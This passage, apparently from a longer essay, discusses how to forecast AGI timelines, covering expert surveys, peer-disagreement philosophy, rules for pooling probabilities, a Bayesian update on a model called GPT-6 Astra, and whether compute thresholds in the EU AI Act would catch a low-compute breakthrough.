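In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a small change of wording made a large difference to the forecast. The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Those asked about tasks gave an even chance by 2047, and those asked about occupations gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap is more than three times the gap between Chollet's forecast and that of the institute's experts.

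In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for predictions. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty and disagreement. They prefer AAAI's approach of asking scientists to reflect on their own field.

The criticism is only partly fair to AI Impacts, which asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance. For machines doing every task, the 10 percent year was 2027, two decades before the median. But a median doesn't show whether respondents are split. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers expect AGI in 2035 because present methods will be enough, and 49 expect it in 2080 because an idea is missing. The median is 2035. If two researchers move from the first group to the second, it becomes 2080, although opinion has hardly changed.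 The program-search thesis could split researchers in this way, so the spread of answers matters more than the median.

Low response rates could bias the results of all these surveys. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, or about 14 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on the panel behind the AAAI report, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the perspective of people worried about AI catastrophe. If others refused for the same reason, the results would overrepresent people who take such scenarios seriously, who may also expect AGI sooner.

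O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The people who ignored the email may differ from those who answered, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

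### Questions about a sudden jump

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, which it described as a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of those who answered in 2023 thought the argument for this had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

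So sudden progress is not a fringe idea among AI researchers, but this question concerns a different cause from the program-search thesis. The loop starts once AI can do nearly all research, perhaps after years of gradual improvement in language models. In the sudden branch, a new algorithm causes the jump, possibly before AI can do much research. A respondent could consider one likely and the other very unlikely.

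A survey could separate the two by asking for the chance that AGI requires a learning method that doesn't develop out of language models, the chance each year that somebody finds that method, and the time it would then take to build AGI with it. Those answers would supply p, h and the delay in the mixture formula. Respondents would have little evidence for h, but they would at least be disagreeing about the right quantity.

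## How much weight a forecaster should give the view

No survey gives a value for p, the credence in the program-search thesis, so a forecaster has to set it by weighing the evidence together with the opinions of people who disagree about the thesis. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which you have to decide what to believe when someone you consider as good a judge as yourself reaches the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

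### Disagreement between equals

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) argues that you should give the two opinions equal weight. He imagines two friends who judge horse races and consider each other equally reliable. If one is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did, each should think they are equally likely to be right. Suppose one of them instead stayed 70 percent confident in her own judgement whenever they disagreed. After many races, she would conclude that she was the better judge without learning any of the results, which Elga considers absurd.

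*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) applies the equal-weight view to degrees of belief. Under this view, if one person gives a claim 50 percent and an equally good judge gives it 10 percent, both should move to 30. A forecaster who gives the program-search thesis 20 percent and disagrees with an equally good judge who gives it 60 percent should likewise move to 40.

Kelly rejects this rule because it lets opinions replace the evidence they are about. On his "total evidence view", other people's opinions are one more piece of evidence, to be weighed alongside the original arguments and data. His example is a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, who each independently reject it. One rejection should make the mathematician less confident, because anyone can make a mistake, but it should not cancel evidence as strong as a valid proof. As more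 colleagues independently reject the proof, their opinions come to outweigh it. Kelly's view also avoids the absurdity in the horse-race example, because it sets no fixed level of confidence for every disagreement.

The equal-weight view has another problem, which Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out: many philosophers reject it, so anyone who believes it has to lower their confidence in it. According to *more hope for conciliationism*, views of this type have received largely negative attention since the early papers. (Counting those critics as a reason to reject the equal-weight view would, of course, come close to using it.)

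For program search, the two views differ most over p. There is a lot of direct evidence about what language models can learn, so on Kelly's view a forecaster who has studied it carefully may stay closer to their own estimate of p. Other people's estimates matter more for h, the yearly chance that somebody finds the missing idea, because there is hardly any direct evidence about it.

Elga's view is also less demanding than it sounds. It requires you to give equal weight only to people you would have expected, before thinking the question through, to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the moral questions connected with it. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about those other questions, so she has no reason to treat Beth as an equal on abortion.

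The dispute over program search is similar, involving disagreements about what benchmarks measure, whether reasoning models are still language models and how much Astra's training resembled the games it played. Someone who thinks Chollet is wrong about all of these can discount his opinion on the thesis, and Chollet can discount theirs. Elga's view therefore gives a forecaster who already belongs to one camp an easy way to stay there, although Elga thinks that most of us defer too little and does not want people to stop listening to opponents. It is safer to judge both camps by things that don't depend on who is right about AI.

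### Track record, shared sources and money

Neither camp has an especially good record on whether language models would solve the ARC puzzles, the question that divided them in 2024. Patel told Chollet that friends at leading laboratories had expected the models to solve them easily, but got only about 25 percent on the public set when they tried Claude 3 Opus. Chollet thought existing methods had reached a plateau and doubted that language models alone would succeed. He was right that models needed to adapt while working on a problem, but just six months later o3 could do so.

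People who extend trends have done better than the sceptics since then, but mostly at predicting test scores. Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. A forecaster should therefore give the trend forecasters somewhat more weight. But a forecaster who already trusts Chollet's judgement less because of o3 and Astra shouldn't also count them in full as evidence against his thesis, because that would use the same evidence twice.

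Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence when they learned from the same sources. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. If students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement is no further evidence that it is true.

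A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much agreement is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.5, nine forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about 2. Many people with short timelines use the same few charts and read each other's work, so their errors are probably correlated. The program search camp is no more independent. Much of its case comes from Chollet, who also designed the benchmark and helped found both the foundation that runs it and a company betting on the thesis. Byrnes's doubts about language models are more independent because he reached them by studying the brain, although he thinks the missing idea is something other than program search.

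Both camps also have money at stake. AI companies can raise more if investors believe present methods will soon lead to AGI, while Ndea can raise more if investors believe those methods will fail but AGI is still close enough to be worth funding. Academic critics may have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect.

A claim is less informative when the speaker has a financial interest in it, though it may still be true. Suppose a founder would call their method promising 95 percent of the time if it was, and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the founder say so should raise your odds that the method is promising by only about a fifth. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Chollet's praise for o3 is one example, since he credited a rival approach with part of the ability he had said was missing.

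These tests don't clearly favour either camp. They mostly reduce the value of counting supporters, which leaves p depending more on the direct evidence.

### Nine forecasters at 1 percent and one at 30

A forecaster who has decided whose estimates to use can still combine them in more than one way. If nine of ten forecasters put the chance of a sudden jump at 1 percent and the other puts it at 30 percent, the arithmetic mean is 3.9 percent.

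The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 1 percent is odds of 1/99 and 30 percent is odds of 3/7. Multiplying all ten odds and taking the tenth root gives

(1/99)^0.9 × (3/7)^0.1 ≈ 0.0147

which is a probability of about 1.4 percent.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls these methods linear and logarithmic pooling, and points out that logarithmic pooling gives low probabilities more weight. If the nine forecasters lowered their estimates from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 3.9 to 3.1 percent, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.4 to about 0.2 percent. If the nine had good reasons for being so confident, the geometric mean would be the better choice.

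*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows when each pooling rule is exact. For two forecasters, the geometric mean is exact if both report the same evidence, or if each has studied a sample of the same size. If they have separate evidence, neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50 percent, collect independent evidence and each end up at 25 percent. Their combined evidence supports 10 percent, lower than either estimate.

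The same essay argues for the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. The mixture formula from the second section is an average of this kind. The arithmetic mean also keeps the probabilities of different outcomes consistent. Suppose three forecasters each give 50 percent to a different branch (late, sudden or gradual) and 25 percent to each of the other two. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each branch 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. Scaling the figures up to 100 would make the chance of the sudden branch depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two.

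In the comments, one reader objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader gave an example where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess that the chance is tiny because the sequence is long, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates look similar in both examples, so a forecaster has to ask the outlier for their reasons.

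If the forecaster at 30 percent believes that an idea is missing, and the other nine have simply assumed that nothing is, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. The geometric mean is more reasonable if all ten have considered both possibilities. Someone who sees a 3 percent chance that an idea is missing, and a 30 percent chance of a sudden jump if one is, will report about 1 percent. That person disagrees with the forecaster at 30 percent only about p. It would then make more sense to combine the ten estimates of p first and calculate the chance of a jump from the result.

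The geometric mean has the better record in actual forecasting. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 questions about world politics, and found that the geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Making the combined forecast more extreme (closer to 0 or 100 percent) improved it again. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites this study as evidence that logarithmic pooling works very well on real data.

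The geometric mean of forecasts was also more accurate than the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened) of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. On a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, the figures were 0.370 and 0.392. Lower is better on both measures. Making the combined forecasts much more extreme worsened the logarithmic score, so that adjustment is risky when the forecasters are not known to be too cautious.

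The arithmetic mean has some support too. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging probabilities can help when the individual forecasters are overconfident, though it can produce badly calibrated results even when every forecaster is well calibrated (events they give 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time). Forecasters may well be overconfident about AGI, and none of these tests included an event that might be decades away.

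How you weight the forecasts can matter more than which mean you use. On the Metaculus questions, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean improved the logarithmic score from 0.438 to 0.409 when all forecasts had equal weight. Keeping the arithmetic mean but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the score to 0.392.

The same is true of the ten forecasters. If nine of them have correlated errors and count as only 1.8 independent forecasters, while the tenth is independent of them, the arithmetic mean rises from 3.9 to about 11 percent and the geometric mean from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. These higher figures are reasonable only if the tenth forecaster is about as reliable as the others. If the tenth forecaster's 30 percent is a careless guess, it deserves less weight even if it is independent.

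### An illustrative update on GPT-6 Astra

New evidence can change p through Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. As an illustration, take a forecaster who gave the strong form 30 percent before Astra's results. Suppose the forecaster thought that a language model had a 20 percent chance of doing so well on unfamiliar games by now if the strong form was true, and a 60 percent chance if it was false. The new credence is

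(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5 percent

The probability of the weak form hardly changes, because it covers both the case where language models can't acquire efficient program search and the case where they can. The table splits the forecaster's beliefs accordingly, using invented numbers that agree with the calculation above.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the result | After |
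|---|---|---|---|
| Search is needed, and language models can't acquire it (strong form) | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Search is needed, and language models can acquire it | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Search is not needed | 40% | 45% | 37.5% |

Credence in the weak form, which is the sum of the top two rows, rises from 60 to 62.5 percent. The strong form loses credence, mostly to the view that language models can learn to search, which also falls under the weak form.

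The result depends on the two likelihoods and the starting probability. If the forecaster had given Astra a 40 percent chance of success under the strong form instead of 20, perhaps because OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, the probability of the strong form would fall only to 22 percent. If that chance were 5 percent, the probability would fall to about 3 percent. Someone who started at 60 percent and accepted the original likelihoods would end at 33 percent.

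Repeating the whole update for every high score would be a mistake. Success on the second version of ARC-AGI made success on the third more likely, whether or not the strong form is true. Treating the two successes as independent results of equal strength would cut the probability of the strong form from 30 percent to under 5 percent, which is too much.

In the mixture formula, p should be the strong form's 12.5 percent, because in the other two rows no one has to find a separate idea. With the same illustrative trend and an h of 5 percent a year, lowering p from 30 to 12.5 percent raises the chance of AGI within 4 years from 41 to 46 percent, and within 9 years from 67 to 75 percent. A forecaster who suspects that language models lack something else, such as Byrnes's brain-like learning, should add a share to p for that.

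### Can the thesis be wrong?

A believer in the strong form of the thesis can now say that language models have learned to search for programs, so it was right all along. Critics could reply that a thesis consistent with both the failure and the success of language models can't be tested. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

The criticism is fair if someone now defends only the weak form but keeps the strong form's later date for AGI. Chollet has largely avoided this by moving his forecast earlier.

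He had also said beforehand what would change his mind. In 2024 he told Patel that the question was empirical and that he wanted to see a model adapt on the spot to something new that it could not have found in its training data. Semafor reported a similar remark from him about the third version while the best models still scored below 1 percent. So he did not invent the weak form afterwards to explain Astra's success.

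The weak form would be false if a system learned unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as a person without forming compact explanations of them. Researchers could test this by stopping a model like Astra from writing down rules and checking whether it got worse at new games. If it didn't, they could look for the rules inside the network. But any computer system runs a program in some sense, so a defender could always claim that the program was hidden in the parameters. To make the weak form testable, its defenders need to define in advance what counts as a hidden rule. For example, a rule might count only if changing it altered the model's predictions in the way the rule implied.

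The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more forgiving than Popper. He thought scientists could reasonably revise a theory after a failure, provided the revision predicted something new. When language models did well on tests of knowledge, sceptics said those tests measured the wrong thing and that models would fail on ARC. This was a risky prediction, and it held for several years. If sceptics now say the third version of ARC-AGI also measured the wrong thing, they should name another test that language models will fail and say how long they expect the failure to last.

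### What would change p or h

The table lists observations that should change a forecast, some of which would affect p and h differently.

| Observation | Effect on p | Effect on h or the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A new method learns unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as a person, using little computation | Large rise | The idea may have arrived, leaving mainly the delay |
| A language model does the same | Fall | Little |
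| A system that isn't a language model leads on several unrelated tests | Rise | Rise |
| Independent groups reproduce steady gains in general program search | Small rise | Rise |
| Existing language models do well on a new type of test at the first attempt | Fall | Little |
| General capability stalls for years while spending on training keeps growing | Rise | Fall |

The new method has to use little computation, so that it can't rely on practice on millions of generated tasks. The total should include training any neural guide. A reasonable limit is about 10^24 operations, the rough estimate given earlier for thirty years of computation by a human brain.

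A new system should also lead on several unrelated tests, since specialised programs with no general ability have done well on ARC-AGI's first version. If one system led in mathematics, unfamiliar games and the discovery of scientific laws, using the same learning method for all three and no hand-written routines for any of them, that would be much stronger evidence than a lead on one test.

A long plateau would make AGI look further away by raising the probability of the strong form and lowering h. If a three-year stall had a 5 percent chance of happening if present methods were enough and a 30 percent chance if they weren't, a forecaster who gave the strong form 12.5 percent would raise it to 46 percent. Three more years without the missing idea would also lower h from 11 to about 8 percent a year, under Laplace's rule with a 2019 start. But a plateau could also appear because companies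 had paused training or kept their best models private, so a forecaster would have to check that more computation had gone into training and had brought little improvement.

### Planning for an unlikely jump

With p at 12.5 percent and h at 5 percent a year, the chance that the strong form is true and somebody finds the idea within four years is about 2.3 percent. If half of such discoveries led to a powerful system with little computation, the chance of getting such a system this way within four years would be about 1.2 percent.

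A risk this small can still justify action if the harm would be large and the precaution is cheap. Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent $50 million of damage from a sudden jump. It is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 2 percent. The ten forecasters' arithmetic mean of 3.9 percent is above that threshold and their geometric mean of 1.4 percent is below it, so a planner's decision can depend on the pooling rule.

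Some laws regulate AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold works reasonably well for language models, because computation is easy to estimate before training and larger models have usually been more capable.

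A system produced by a low-compute breakthrough could fall far below the law's threshold. Byrnes's guess for training a human-level system, about 2 × 10^22 operations, is a five-hundredth of the threshold. A system that needed as many operations as the middle estimate for a human brain over thirty years would reach a tenth of it. But if Greenblatt is right that the first version of a new method will need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, the same brain estimate gives 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. The law would then apply to the first such system but might not apply to later ones that needed less computation.

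A system that uses program search might also need little computation for training but a great deal to search for each answer, and the threshold counts only training. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, which partly solves the problem. But officials first have to find out that the model exists and is unusually capable, and a small company might have no reason to tell them.

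Lowering the threshold to 10^22 operations would be a clumsy solution. Ten H100s running at full speed could perform that many in 12 days, which would cost about $7,000 at $2.50 an hour per chip, or perhaps $20,000 at realistic speeds. The law would therefore cover many student and university projects, nearly all of them harmless. Regulators would have to examine thousands of systems to find one that mattered, and would probably have less time for the largest models.

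This is part of a wider argument for preparing mainly for the more likely path. On the illustrative numbers, present methods have about a 44 percent chance of reaching AGI within four years without a separate new idea, compared with 2.3 percent for a newly discovered method. Regulators can also test existing language models, study their failures and require specific safeguards. Nobody knows what a successful program-search system would look like or which safety methods would work on it, so money spent preparing for one could easily go to the wrong problem.

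The argument is strongest against expensive precautions designed for one imagined algorithm. It is weaker against measures that would help on either path, such as better security at laboratories, protection for employees who report dangers, and tests of what a system can do, however it was built. A rule based on these tests could cover a small program that learned unfamiliar tasks as well as the largest language models. It would need safeguards against developers who deliberately scored badly, and small laboratories would need a cheap first test, with a full investigation only if the results were unusual. A few officials could also follow new learning methods and ask for a demonstration when one did surprisingly well. This would cost much less than supervising the largest companies, and would make the Commission's power to designate smaller models more useful.
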